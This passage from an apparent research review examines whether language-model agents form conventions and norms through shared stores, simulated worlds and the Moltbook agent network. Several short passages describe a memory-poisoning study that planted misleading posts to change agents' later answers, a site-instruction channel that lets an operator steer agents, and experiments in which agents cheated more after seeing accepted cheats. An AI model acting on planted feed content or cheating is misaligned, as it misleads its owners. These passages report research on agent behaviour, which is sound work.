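The ratio stops changing when 4r² = 0.1, which gives r = 0.158, or about 14% "dar-ta". Every group reaches this value from any starting mix, so the outcome isn't arbitrary.

In another example from Claidière and colleagues, each use of A adds one A and removes 0.1 of a B, and each use of B adds one B and removes 0.1 of an A. Whichever is ahead tends to increase its lead, so the winner depends on chance early on. Claidière and colleagues count both cases as cultural attraction, but only the second could produce a convention. Finding culture in Sperber's sense therefore doesn't show which of the two processes is occurring.

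Their discussion of colour words offers a way to tell the difference. "Red" means much the same in many languages because people's eyes work in much the same way. The meaning of "indigo" is less stable, but indigo-dyed cloth can keep it steady where people see it. For language agents, a theme that appears in run after run resembles "red" because it depends on what the models have in common. A term that lasts in only one run resembles "indigo" because something in that group's surroundings has to keep it in use.

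### What carried the words

The models, the prompt and the cycle numbers were the same for all five runs of a mix, so they can't explain why a lasting term was unique to one run. The term must have spread through the store or the inboxes, which are both outside the agents, but Jones and Hauert didn't test which. An agent could have told another about the Ghost-Orchard in a message, and the recipient could then have written about it in the store, where the program counted it. If the terms spread mainly through the inboxes, the experiment would be a case of agents talking to each other rather than coordinating through a shared record.

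The simplest check would be to remove the inboxes. Abrahamsson and colleagues made a similar comparison by giving each agent a private store behind an unchanged interface. The experiment lacks a control of this kind, which the test of dependence on the record requires, so it hasn't passed that test for the store.

The role of decay is also uncertain. Jones and Hauert suggest that it works like evolutionary pressure, because only text that agents care to rewrite survives. But every run had decay, so they acknowledge that they can't say whether it caused anything. They plan to vary the rate of corruption next, down to zero. An experiment on a different system, *Waggle* (2026), gives some idea of what might happen. Its agents had to reorganise their work after receiving new evidence. Without decay, they still recovered most of their performance but took longer to clear out old information.

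Decay might even make it harder to keep a custom. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) examines chains in which each agent leaves a short note for its successor. After eight agents, a chain had progressed only as far as a single agent does in about four lives. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one, and an agent that could read the original record recovered most of what was lost. In Jones and Hauert's store, the originals disappear after about 16 cycles, so agents must work from rewritten versions. In a permanent store, they could return to the first description of the Ghost-Orchard, and its meaning might change less.

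It is unclear how far the result extends beyond this setup. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, argue that a pattern in a group of language models counts as a finding only if it survives changes to incidental details of the design. Jones and Hauert's own trials suggest that the prompt is more than incidental. When they replaced "Explore and play!" with "Research create play!", groups tended to start with project management or imitation academic papers, though they didn't stick to them. A prompt that asks for play may be especially likely to produce invented places and characters, and agents with ordinary office tasks might have much less reason to keep using a term.

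The runs also don't show whether the agents treated any of these terms as the right one to use. An agent that continues a story about Lyra has to call her Lyra for the story to make sense, whether or not others would object to a new name. The vocabulary and recurrence measures don't distinguish approval from continuation, so they provide no evidence of norms.

Swapping stores between groups would directly test whether the store carries the custom. The test would not need another 100 cycles, because memoryless agents are newcomers in every cycle and have no old habits to unlearn. An experimenter could save the stores from the Ghost-Orchard and Aetheria runs, then show each one to 50 fresh agents with the same models, prompt, cycle number and empty inboxes. If the store carries the custom, agents shown the first store should continue with the Ghost-Orchard, and agents shown the second should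 continue with Aetheria. Replacing "Ghost-Orchard" with a made-up word throughout a copy of the store would then show whether agents keep a term because it is in the record or because they would have chosen it anyway.

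## Experiments that isolate the shared store or world

Jones and Hauert's agents could message one another and write to a common store, so their vocabulary could have spread through either channel. In November 2026, Abrahamsson and colleagues tested a store on its own. Their agents couldn't send messages, and no prompt mentioned other agents. The study followed a July 2026 incident in which AI agents communicated through infrastructure not designed for that purpose.

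### Two halves of one sum

Each run has four agents, all copies of one model, and each gets a short arithmetic problem. Two of the problems are halves of a single computation, and the other two are self-contained. At each step, an agent can list the names of the entries in the shared store, read an entry, write one or submit its answer. Entries don't show who wrote them. The prompt describes the store as a place to save intermediate work.

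In one run with GPT-6 Astra, agents 0 and 2 both had to report the product C_A times C_B. Agent 0 had to compute C_B, the sum of the digits of 861298, and agent 2 had to compute C_A, the sum of the digits of 659838, but neither knew the other's number.

| Step | Agent 0 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the entries and finds none | Lists the entries and finds none |
| 2 | Saves 34 as C_B | Saves 39 as C_A |
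| 3 | Lists the entries and sees C_A | Lists the entries and sees C_B |
| 4 | Reads C_A and gets 39 | Reads C_B and gets 34 |
| 5 | Lists the entries again | Lists the entries again |
| 6 | Submits 1,326 | Submits 1,326 |

Agents 1 and 3 each had to find the eighth term of a different sequence. Both saved their answer as "eighth_term", so agent 3's 77 replaced agent 1's 52. Agent 1 read the entry back, noticed that 77 was wrong and submitted 52 instead. The two agents had picked the same name without seeing each other's choice, as one might expect from copies of the same model working on similar problems.

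### Removing only the sharing

Abrahamsson and colleagues removed the store. With GPT-5-nano, both agents that held halves answered correctly in 15 of 49 runs with the store, but never without it. However, this control also changed the prompt and left agents with only one operation, which might have affected how they worked.

Giving each agent a private store was a smaller change, because the prompt stayed the same. With GPT-6 Astra, it cut the number of runs in which both agents were right from 49 of 50 to 0 in the original implementation, and from 47 of 50 to 0 in another researcher's implementation. The agents still used the store, and in every run, shared or private, at least one of the two agents with halves wrote something to it. In the original implementation, these agents performed more store operations when the store was private (6.2 each, against 5.0 when it was shared), because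 they kept looking for a value that never arrived.

A score of zero was almost certain with private stores, since an agent that lacked its partner's number could only guess. The control still rules out a leak elsewhere in the program, or a clue in the prompt that let agents solve the problem alone. In the 1,214 runs of the main study where no agent read another's entry, the two agents never both found the answer. The experiment therefore shows that success depended on the shared record.

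### A second look at the store

Every prompt in the main study included instructions to keep working through obstacles and to "check your workspace again before submitting". When the researchers deleted the second instruction, the number of runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another agent's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. The second implementation gave the same figures.

According to the logs, the instruction had this effect by getting agents to look at the store again after their partner had written. Every agent with a half listed the entries at its first step, when the store was still empty, and its partner typically wrote something one step later. With the instruction, 99 of 100 agents in the original implementation looked again after their partner had written, and all 99 read the entry. Without it, none of the 100 did. In 71 of those cases the partner never wrote anything, in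 16 the agent had already submitted by the time its partner wrote, and in 13 the agent carried on without looking again.

The instruction encouraged both writing and looking for GPT-6 Astra, but only looking for GPT-5.4-mini in the original implementation. Without the instruction in that implementation, the number of runs in which an agent read another's entry fell from 33 to 11 out of 50, while agents with halves wrote in about as many runs as before.

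The second look mattered because all the agents started together with an empty store. In another condition, the researchers put both halves in the store before the run. All four models then found the missing half, usually at the second step, and both agents answered correctly in at least 48 of 50 runs in the original implementation. In this respect, at least, memoryless agents should find it easier to pick up a custom than to start one, because an agent that joins an established record can learn from it at once, while agents that start a record together have to check it again.

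Agents also have to open the record. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that agents tend not to do this in AI Village, a project in which AI agents work alongside one another. They write guides for newcomers but don't direct newcomers to them, and they document lessons that they later have to rediscover. They can search the project's history, but Asterisk reports that they haven't made it part of how they work. A program that puts recent entries into every prompt would avoid this problem because agents wouldn't have to decide to look.

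### Models that read but don't write

The nine models in the main study behaved very differently. The table shows the share of valid runs in which each event occurred. The last column comes from the second implementation, which used the original prompts.

| Model | An agent with a half wrote something | An agent read another's entry | Both agents with halves were right | An agent read another's entry (second implementation) |
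|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 100% | 68% | too few valid runs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| GPT-5-nano | 100% | 92% | 31% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69% | 53% | 24% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31% | 6% | 1% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18% | 4% | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

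The order doesn't match how the companies rank their own models. For example, OpenAI's smallest model usually read other agents' entries, while Google's Pro model never did.

Most of the variation came from writing. Across both implementations, a list showed an agent another agent's entry in 501 valid runs, and in 493 of them an agent went on to read one. In the extreme case, Gemini 3.7 Flash, agents with halves wrote nothing in 100 runs, but when the researchers supplied the halves in advance, both agents answered correctly in all 50 runs. With this prompt, a group of such agents could follow a record that someone else had started but would probably never start its own.

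Reading another agent's entry wasn't always enough either. GPT-5-nano agents read one in 92% of runs, but both answers were right in only 31%. The 92% figure counts reading any entry that another agent wrote, even a useless one.

### What the replication changed

A researcher from the same group built the second implementation from a written protocol, without the original code or results. Before comparing outcomes, the two sides exchanged digital fingerprints of their files so that neither could change a file unnoticed.

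In one important departure from the planned order, the original researcher produced most of the main study's data after seeing some early figures from the replication, although the prompts and settings were already fixed. The later comparisons of shared with private stores, and of prompts with and without the instruction to check again, followed the planned order.

Before receiving the original prompts, the second researcher ran the experiment with new wording and found much less coordination. GPT-6 Astra agents read another agent's entry in 41 of 50 runs, but both agents were right in only 13. The wording may not fully explain the difference, because the researcher also asked the OpenAI models to reason less and used a program that discarded any reply with text outside a strict format. This format rule eliminated every run with Claude Haiku 4.5.

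A similar problem affected GPT-5.4-mini in the later comparison of shared and private stores. With a shared store and the full instruction, its agents read another agent's entry in 33 of 50 runs in the original implementation but in only 6 of 29 valid runs in the second implementation. There, the model often replied with several actions at once, and the program rejected these replies. Half of them began with an attempt to write, so the program was removing many of the agents that were about to leave entries for others to read.

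The new wording also produced a case of false coordination. In 17 of 50 runs, a GPT-5-nano agent read an entry that another had written, although no agent in those runs listed the entries. Most of these reads used generic names such as "calc" and "temp". In 61 of the 76 reads, an agent was reading a name it had used itself, after another agent had overwritten the value. No pair found the right answer.

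These collisions come from the prior, because when copies of a model choose the same names, they overwrite one another's entries. Someone who counted only how often agents read each other's entries could mistake the collisions for an exchange of information. Abrahamsson and colleagues therefore recommend excluding cases in which an agent returns to a name it has already used.

### Reading a trace and writing for a reader

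An agent can use another agent's work without realising that anyone else is there. In the original main study, 381 agents with halves read an entry that another agent had written, and only 21 mentioned another party in their reasoning. One Claude Haiku 4.5 agent expected the missing value to be "in the cache from another worker". Twenty of the 21 did so before seeing any other agent's entry, so they had guessed from the task that another party was involved. None of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents mentioned anyone else. Most agents seem to have treated the missing half as a variable to look up.

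It is harder to tell why agents wrote. They wrote about as often in private stores as in shared ones, which Abrahamsson and colleagues count as evidence that they weren't writing to be read. But the prompts were identical in both conditions, so an agent that believed it had a reader would have written just as readily in a private store. The similar rates are consistent both with agents keeping notes for themselves and with agents hoping someone else would see the notes. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling some agents that the store will be wiped when they finish and others that another worker will use it next.

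In Tummolini and Castelfranchi's terms, a saved half is a sign, and this experiment provides no evidence that any agent meant it as a signal. Other agents do seem to write for readers. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) reports that agents left messages in shared files without being told to cooperate, and that communicating could improve their performance. In their messages and reasoning, they considered whether their own observations were enough and whether their peers' information was relevant. In one run, agents using a model called Argon began organising a joint effort before trying to solve the task alone. Models differed in how they responded when learning alone was harder or when the agents' situations were more alike.

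This matters more for norms than for conventions. Agents could come to share a format by reusing what they find, even if none of them meant to teach it. But rebukes and approval are normally addressed to someone, so agents that treat a store as their own notebook have little reason to write them.

### From a solved sum to a convention

The agents in this experiment had private memory for the length of a run. The design depends on this memory because an agent can see the results of listing or reading only in its record of its own steps.

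A version for memoryless agents would have to include the store's contents in every prompt. An agent could then save its half if it was missing, and submit the product once both halves were there. It wouldn't need to remember its earlier actions, much as a wasp building a funnel only needs to see which stage it has reached.

The agents also didn't need to develop a naming convention, because both agents' instructions already used the names C_A and C_B. In the original main study, agents read another agent's entry 615 times, and 396 of those reads used a name from the task. If the instructions had left the halves unnamed, agents would have had to choose names, and different groups might have chosen different ones.

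Finally, nothing had to last. The run ended when the agents submitted their answers, and the example above took less than three minutes.

### Devices as a record

SwarmWorld, which Pal, Wang and Buehler released in August 2026, gives agents something longer-lived to pass on. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) describes hundreds of initially identical language-model agents in a simulated space where each sees only its surroundings. They design devices from the available materials and write programs called controllers to operate them. The simulator determines whether a device works, regardless of what the agents believe about it.

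The researchers then remove the agents and test the devices under disturbances that the agents never encountered. A device that worked only because an agent kept adjusting it would presumably fail. The test therefore measures what the agents built into their world, separately from anything they know.

Later agents copied and refined earlier devices. According to Envisioning, most reuse began when an agent observed an existing device rather than when another agent told it about one, though the summary gives no percentage. Agents could also read an existing controller and run it again, which Envisioning calls executable inheritance.

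Agents inherit practices differently here than in Jones and Hauert's store, where text decayed and agents had to keep reconstructing it. A controller can run unchanged, so a method can survive even if the agent using it couldn't have invented it. An agent that wants to improve the method can start from a working version. Downes's (2026) commentary on the study quotes its description of the world as "an external memory and transmission medium".

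The agents also took on different roles without being assigned them. Some explored, while others built devices, maintained them or coordinated the work. Role changes correlated with the society's level of technology. Since the agents were identical at first, the model and its prior can't explain why one became a builder and another a caretaker. The difference must have come from chance or from what each agent had encountered. For instance, a broken device might prompt whichever agent is nearby to repair it.

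Pal and colleagues compared these societies with isolated search, in which agents work separately and only the best result counts. The societies produced a broader and more resilient collection of devices, but isolated search remained competitive at producing the single strongest device. Many separate attempts are a good way to find one exceptional design. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of finding it at least once. Downes quotes the study's conclusion that interaction helps most when success depends on "building and maintaining a technological ecology".

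Unlike a private-store control, which isolates the effect of sharing, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the devices. According to Downes, the connected agents shared communication and a culture as well as a world. Isolating the devices' effect would require a society whose agents can see one another's devices but can't exchange messages. Envisioning adds that explicit cultural mechanisms increased collaboration, but that their practical benefits depended on the outcome and the timescale.

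It is also unclear how far SwarmWorld applies to memoryless agents, because neither Envisioning nor Downes reports what an agent remembers of its own past. An agent that remembers building a device could carry the method to another place in its own memory. Evidence that a newcomer learned the method from the device alone would be more relevant.

Devices that spread because they work can still have arbitrary features. To find them, an experimenter could change one detail of a device in the simulator and run the same disturbances again. If performance stayed the same, the detail would be arbitrary. If separate societies settled on different versions of that detail, and newcomers kept copying the local version, each society would have a convention preserved in objects.

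## How a public feed reaches an agent on Moltbook

In the experiments on shared stores and lists, researchers decided what each agent could read and remember. On Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents, that depends on how the site presents posts and how each owner sets up their agent. Moltbook has far more activity than any of the experiments, but to interpret what its agents write, we need to know how the feed gets into an agent's context window and how long it stays there.

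### The site and the software

Moltbook, a discussion site that resembles Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Agents post in topic-based communities called submolts, comment, and vote posts up or down, while people are meant only to watch. Fortune (2026) reports that its creator, Matt Schlicht, wanted an agent to do more than answer email, and built the site with that agent's help. On March 10, 2026, Meta said it had agreed to buy Moltbook and would bring its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

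The latest available count comes from *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October), which analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. These are totals, so they don't show how busy the site is today. Much of the activity came early. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.4 million posts and 11.7 million comments after three weeks, about a third of the posts and three-fifths of the comments in the later total, if the two counts are comparable.

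Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, formerly called Moltbot, an open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. An OpenClaw agent can use files, websites and messaging apps, and it can keep notes from one conversation to the next. A screenshot published by the programmer Simon Willison shows how an agent joins Moltbook. The owner tells the agent to read a file on Moltbook's website and follow its instructions. The agent signs up and sends the owner a link, and the owner posts a tweet to prove ownership.

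### One heartbeat

OpenClaw wakes its agents on a schedule, so they can act without a message from their owner. Each waking is called a heartbeat. Dube and colleagues inspected the configuration of one Moltbook agent, "Corvus", and reconstructed what happens:

1. Every 30 minutes to four hours, OpenClaw wakes the agent and assembles its context window.
2. The agent downloads Moltbook's current instructions from the site.
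3. It browses popular posts and reads comments.
4. It acts in a set order of priority, with responding first, then upvoting, commenting and writing new posts.
5. The session ends, and the agent loses what it read unless it has saved it.

Most of the context window is filled before the agent reads a single post:

| Text in the context window | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|
| System prompt | 9,600 |
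| Descriptions of the agent's tools | 8,000 |
| Stored information about its Moltbook activity | 3,750 |
| Configuration files, including identity and long-term memory | 3,430 |
| Moltbook's instructions | 500 |
| Total before any posts | 25,300 |
| One post of typical length | 200 |

The post makes up less than 0.8% of the combined text. Session history, which the total leaves out, adds at least another 2,000 tokens.

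An agent also sees only a selection of the feed. Moltbook can rank posts as "Hot", "New" or "Top", so upvotes influence what later agents read. Moderators can also pin posts, and each result an agent requests is cut off at 4,000 characters. In the music market that Salganik and colleagues built, differences between groups were larger when songs were ranked by downloads, and a ranked feed could likewise magnify early chance differences.

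The site can also keep track of an agent's conversations for it. In a log on ChatBotKit, an agent fetched the instructions, opened its Moltbook dashboard and found five unread notifications about two of its posts. It replied to some of the comments, then marked every notification as read. An agent that had forgotten the exchange could tell from those marks which notifications it had already handled. Like the inboxes in Jones and Hauert's experiment, the notifications are something between private memory and a shared record.

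### What an agent keeps

Dube and colleagues describe three tiers of memory:

- **Session context** holds what the agent is reading and doing now.
- **Daily notes** are files to which the agent adds observations.
- **Long-term memory** is a file of selected facts and decisions called MEMORY.md.

When an agent browses, posts enter only the first tier. They reach the other two only if the agent chooses to write about them. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* says that a new session loads the notes from today and yesterday, along with the long-term file, MEMORY.md. A daily note about a post can therefore return to the context window for about two days without the agent doing anything more, while an entry in MEMORY.md can return indefinitely.

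The first tier can last longer than Dube and colleagues suggest. They write that OpenClaw discards session context after each cycle, but OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* says that heartbeats run by default in the agent's main session, which the agent also uses to talk to its owner. OpenClaw resets sessions daily by default, so an agent that wakes every half hour could have up to 48 heartbeats in one session. It might still see posts from earlier heartbeats, although OpenClaw may trim old results to save space.

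Since March 14, owners have been able to choose a fresh session for every heartbeat, according to a developer's note in OpenClaw's *Generated Docs Artifacts* (2026). Dube and colleagues had stopped collecting data almost a month earlier. By the note's estimate, the option cuts a heartbeat from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. That range is below the count for the fixed text alone in the table, so the two counts can't cover the same things. Even so, the higher figure suggests that some agents were carrying a long history from one heartbeat to the next.

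*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this history can affect what an agent does. The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook and planted misleading posts in it. Their five agents all ran Claude Haiku 4.5 but had different personalities. A single post read during a heartbeat could change an agent's answer to its owner later in the same session.

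Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the planted content reached lasting memory:

| What the owner asked | Saved when the agent read only the planted post | Saved when the feed had 20 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| To jot down anything interesting | 27% | 9% |
| To review the session and save useful findings | 91% | 29% |

So these agents kept nothing from the feed long term unless their owners asked them to save something, though even a vague request was sometimes enough. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) explains that OpenClaw also prompts an agent to write lasting notes when a session nears its size limit, before compressing the conversation. In the paper's experiments, memory across sessions was fairly unreliable.

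Newer versions of OpenClaw also move material from daily notes into long-term memory overnight. According to OpenClaw's *Dreaming*, this process leaves out heartbeat sessions and content from untrusted sources, so it shouldn't pick up much from the feed. An agent can still write to its memory files directly.

By default, therefore, Moltbook agents don't remember the feed from one session to the next, but they can save what they read. They also start each heartbeat with thousands of tokens about their own activity on the site, which is a form of private memory. If a word lasts for months on Moltbook, we can't tell from posts alone whether agents picked it up repeatedly from the feed or some of them saved it in their own files.

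### What the agents wrote

Dube and colleagues collected 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments by 47,379 agents between January 27 and February 18, 2026. They focused on the 100 largest submolts and captured about a quarter of the activity they report for the whole site.

The most active 1% of agents produced 76% of all posts and comments, or about 5,100 each, compared with 16 each for the rest. A phrase could therefore be common on Moltbook because a few hundred agents kept repeating it. Two-thirds of the posts were in one submolt, "general", which leaves less material for comparing separate communities.

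Conversations were short, with 94.7% of comments replying directly to a post, 5.2% replying to one of those comments, and only 0.08% going deeper in a thread. Dube and colleagues attribute this to limited memory, since an agent sees the post it is answering but doesn't keep track of where the conversation is going. However, they didn't compare Moltbook with a similar human forum, so the site's layout or ordinary online habits might explain some of the pattern.

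Short threads would limit customs that need discussion more than customs that agents can copy. An agent can copy a greeting from a post, but two agents who use a word differently have little chance to sort out its meaning when the exchange ends after one reply.

Dube and colleagues also report that 62.3% of comments had little substance, meaning they mainly offered routine praise, promotion or predictable responses. This figure is too high because it includes 408,466 comments that had no assigned topic. That is exactly the number of non-English comments, and the program that sorted comments into topics processed only English. Among English comments, 56% counted as having little substance.

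That percentage comes from a program that grouped comments by topic and measured the share of near-duplicates in each group. If the share was about 79% or more, the program labelled every comment in the group as formulaic, rather than judging each one separately. The researchers didn't check these labels against human judgement.

These repetitive comments may be the most interesting part of the data for someone looking for conventions. Near-duplicates could appear because agents adopted a stock phrase from one another, because one agent posted the same advertisement many times, or because copies of a model all praised a post in the same words. To separate these cases, a researcher could count each agent once per phrase, then check whether agents were more likely to use a phrase soon after it had appeared in a post they had answered.

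### Conditioning and learning

Dube and colleagues argue that most apparent learning among Moltbook agents is short-term conditioning, although some earlier studies described the agents as learning from their peers. They define learning as a lasting change in an agent's behaviour caused by information from another agent. An agent that reads about a security problem and then writes about security has responded to its context window. If it retains nothing about the problem at its next heartbeat, it hasn't learned by this definition.

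They also argue that the group can change even if its members don't. Agents keep reading and rewriting the same stream of posts, which acts as an external memory spread across the site. Suppose one agent calls a forgotten password a "ghost key". A second agent reads the post and uses the phrase in a reply, and a third finds it there the next day. The phrase survives in the posts even if all three agents have forgotten it.

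This distinction makes their conclusion weaker evidence against collective norms than it may seem, because a convention doesn't require individual learning in their sense. De Marzo and colleagues' memoryless agents could agree by responding only to a list of current choices. If Moltbook agents are conditioned by a common stream, they meet at least one requirement for doing the same.

The stream is a less dependable record than that list, though, because a Moltbook agent reads only the posts that the ranking shows it. A phrase has to keep appearing in new or popular posts for agents to keep seeing it. Dube and colleagues infer from how the software works and what the agents wrote that the stream acts as a memory. They didn't trace a phrase from one agent's context window to another agent's post.

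### How much can 200 tokens do?

Dube and colleagues conclude that identity files, instructions and the structure of the context window largely determine what agents write. They reach this conclusion partly because posts take up so little of the window. But a text's length is a poor measure of its influence. In Vaid's experiments, a single accepted cheat in the record made agents cheat far more often, across several models.

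Fixed text also can't explain why an agent responds differently to a post about poetry and one about passwords, because the text is the same both times. The difference has to come from something that changed, though fixed text can explain why most of the agent's replies are polite.

Some of Dube and colleagues' own results suggest that posts affect replies. They used a program to label the emotion in each text. Among direct replies that weren't neutral, 47.8% expressed fear when the post expressed fear, compared with 32.3% when the post expressed joy. This is weak evidence, since agents may choose to answer posts that suit them, and the program agreed with most human reviewers on only 64% of comments and 51% of posts. Still, the difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that a post has little effect because it is short.

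The inspection covered only one agent, and others may differ because owners can change their agents' files, model and memory settings. The inspected version of OpenClaw was released on February 4, eight days after the data began and after the number of active agents had peaked. Some posts may also reflect what owners told their agents to write.

Most importantly, Dube and colleagues didn't vary anything. An experimenter could measure the feed's influence by giving copies of one agent the same 25,300 tokens of fixed text and changing only the posts, or measure the influence of identity files by keeping the posts and changing the files. Dube and colleagues propose a test of the second kind, in which an experimenter would shorten or rotate an identity file and check whether agents write less about themselves.

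### Instructions that every agent receives

The identity file, SOUL.md, is one of two parts of the fixed text that could make agents behave alike without influencing one another. The copy that Dube and colleagues inspected includes the line "You're becoming someone" and says that the agent wakes up fresh each session and that its files are its memory.

This could produce a common theme, but agents with similar files could also write similar posts without reading one another's. One Moltbook agent complained that its memory "dies every session unless I beg the filesystem to remember". Hundreds of posts like this would not be enough to show that the agents had developed a shared story about forgetting. Dube and colleagues estimate that 21.3% of posts were about AI agents themselves, although their program's labels for this agreed with human reviewers only slightly more often than chance.

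The other common influence is the instructions that agents download from Moltbook at each heartbeat. These tell agents to "upvote generously", leave thoughtful comments and put engagement ahead of writing new posts. ClawHub's listing for the add-on that connects agents to the site, *Moltbook*, carries a security warning about this arrangement because whoever runs Moltbook can change how agents behave by editing the instructions.

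The instructions alone could lead Moltbook agents in every submolt to rarely downvote posts and often thank their authors, much as a template guides termites building around their queen. A researcher might mistake this behavior for a norm of kindness.

A rule set by an authority can still become a convention. Sweden's government ordered drivers to switch to the right in 1967, but they have kept to the right since then because everyone else does. Moltbook's instructions might likewise start a habit that agents later maintain by copying one another. One could test this by removing the instruction to upvote generously and leaving the feed unchanged. If agents kept upvoting generously, but only when they could see others doing it, the habit would have become a convention.

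Moltbook's operators could run this test on the live site by giving different agents different instructions. Outside researchers could look for dates when the instructions changed. Because agents download the instructions at every heartbeat, a change should reach most active agents within hours, in every submolt at once. A custom that spreads through the feed should appear in one place first and reach other submolts as agents come across it.

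## Norms, vocabulary and stories found on Moltbook

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that Moltbook's agents hardly changed, however much they interacted. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that most of the site's communities had norms and that agents defended them. Both results could be true because the two studies define their terms very differently.

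### Agents that hardly changed

Li, Li and Zhou define AI socialization as a change in an agent's observable behaviour that comes from sustained interaction with other agents, beyond any drift that would have happened anyway. They analysed 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments, from the site's launch to February 8, 2026. Like Jones and Hauert, they used a model to turn each text into numbers that represent its meaning. They then looked for three kinds of change:

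| Possible change | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents become more like the rest of the site | First and second half of each agent's posts | Small shifts in no common direction |
| Agents move towards what others upvote | An agent's next ten posts against the best and worst scored of its last ten | Same as when scores are shuffled |
| Agents move towards posts they comment on | 20 posts before the comment and 20 after | Same as for random posts from that day |

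The last two tests gave the same answer when Li, Li and Zhou compared words and short phrases instead of meanings.

Memoryless agents should produce these results. If an agent has forgotten a post by its next heartbeat, there is no reason for its next 20 posts to resemble it. The tests would also miss a custom that agents relearn from the feed each time, because it would appear in their posts both before and after any particular comment.

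Li, Li and Zhou also tracked the site's vocabulary. Every day, some phrases appeared for the first time and others for the last. They conclude that the vocabulary kept changing instead of settling. But they counted each distinct phrase once, however often agents used it, so a greeting in half of all posts would count no more than a phrase that appeared twice. A few lasting conventions could easily go unnoticed among thousands of rare phrases. The sample also covers less than two weeks, so a phrase that disappeared on February 5 and returned on February 20 would count as having disappeared for good.

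Finally, the researchers published 45 posts asking agents to name influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received recommendations of real accounts or posts. The agents seem to have had no common set of famous figures. However, an agent answering these posts sees little of the site's history unless it searches for it, so the history may still contain common references that the agents didn't see.

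### Communities with recurring posts

Feng and colleagues combined ten public datasets covering 148,335 agents, about a million posts and 3.2 million comments from January 27 to February 28. They treat a norm as a recurring pattern among a community's posts. A program grouped posts with similar meanings within each of the 189 submolts that had enough posts. A language model then classified each group by whether its ten most typical posts followed a clear norm. It classified 406 of the 861 groups as following one, and these groups came from 130 submolts.

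In a check against posts from mbc-20, a system for trading tokens on Moltbook, the judge recognised groups of token posts almost perfectly. These posts contain a machine-readable code, so a program can identify them with certainty. The judge can therefore describe what posts have in common, but not why agents write them. A submolt for introductions would fill with introductions even if no agent read another's, and traders have to use the token format for the system to work.

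By this definition, a community can have norms even if none of its members has changed. This can happen, for instance, when agents that write about trading gather in one place and agents that write about philosophy gather in another. So the main findings of the two studies don't conflict.

Studies disagree about the effect of upvotes. Feng and colleagues report that agents posted more after receiving their highest score. They measured the share of an agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one, which fell from about 60% among agents with the most karma (Moltbook's running total of approval) to about 35% among those in the middle of the ranking. But this share also depends on how much an agent posts. If every post is equally likely to be the most upvoted, the expected share is 25% for an agent with two posts, 33% for one with three and nearly 50% for one with many. Agents with less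 karma probably posted less, which may explain much of the trend.

Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of agents strayed further from their profile descriptions after their most upvoted post. They didn't check whether the same happened after a randomly chosen date, although their figures show agents straying from their profiles during their first week anyway. Li, Li and Zhou's test with shuffled scores is better evidence, and it suggests upvotes had little effect on what agents wrote.

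### Complaints and warnings

The complaints in MoltNet are more relevant to norms than recurring posts, which don't show what agents approve of. Token posts made up 57% of the data. On February 9, agents published 356,389 of them, 96% of that day's posts. Outside submolts about cryptocurrency, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the token posts in ordinary language. Of these, 305 were complaints, such as "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Some appeared even in submolts that had received no token posts.

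Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for disapproval in replies to posts that give instructions. They used 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. A program labelled a post action-inducing if it contained words such as "run", "must" or "how to", and 18.4% of posts met this test. It counted a comment as norm enforcement if it contained words such as "unsafe" or "risky". Such comments were more common under action-inducing posts than under others, while insults were rare under both. Manik and Wang call the difference significant but don't describe a statistical test.

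These warnings are the closest thing to sanctions that anyone has measured on the site, though they carry no penalty for the recipient. Keyword matching can't distinguish a warning from a reply that merely discusses risk, and posts with instructions may be more likely to concern software security, where such words come up anyway.

Neither study measured how agents would respond without seeing other agents' reactions. Developers train language models to be cautious about risky instructions, and the training data includes many human complaints about spam. An agent might therefore object to the same posts even if it had never seen another agent object. To test this, a researcher could show the posts to fresh agents and include an earlier agent's warning for half of them. If the agents shown the warning objected more often than the others, they would be responding to the other agent's disapproval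 as well as to the post.

We also don't know whether the objections worked. Vaid's experiments showed that a teammate's warning can sharply reduce cheating, but Manik and Wang had no data on what agents did after reading a warning. Feng and colleagues don't report whether token posts became rarer where agents had complained.

### Communities that grew apart

A later study, *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), offers a better comparison between communities. It followed 42 submolts for 18 weeks, using 377,018 posts by 46,258 agents, and measured how much each pair differed in the words they used. The average difference rose by a third, from 0.39 to 0.52, on a scale where zero means two submolts use every word equally often.

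Part of this increase may come from having less text to compare. Activity on Moltbook fell after its launch, and two small samples differ more by chance than two large ones, even if the same agents wrote both. Li, Han and colleagues don't describe a correction for sample size.

Posts became significantly more alike within 12 submolts and significantly less alike within eight. Smaller, specialised submolts were more likely to converge.

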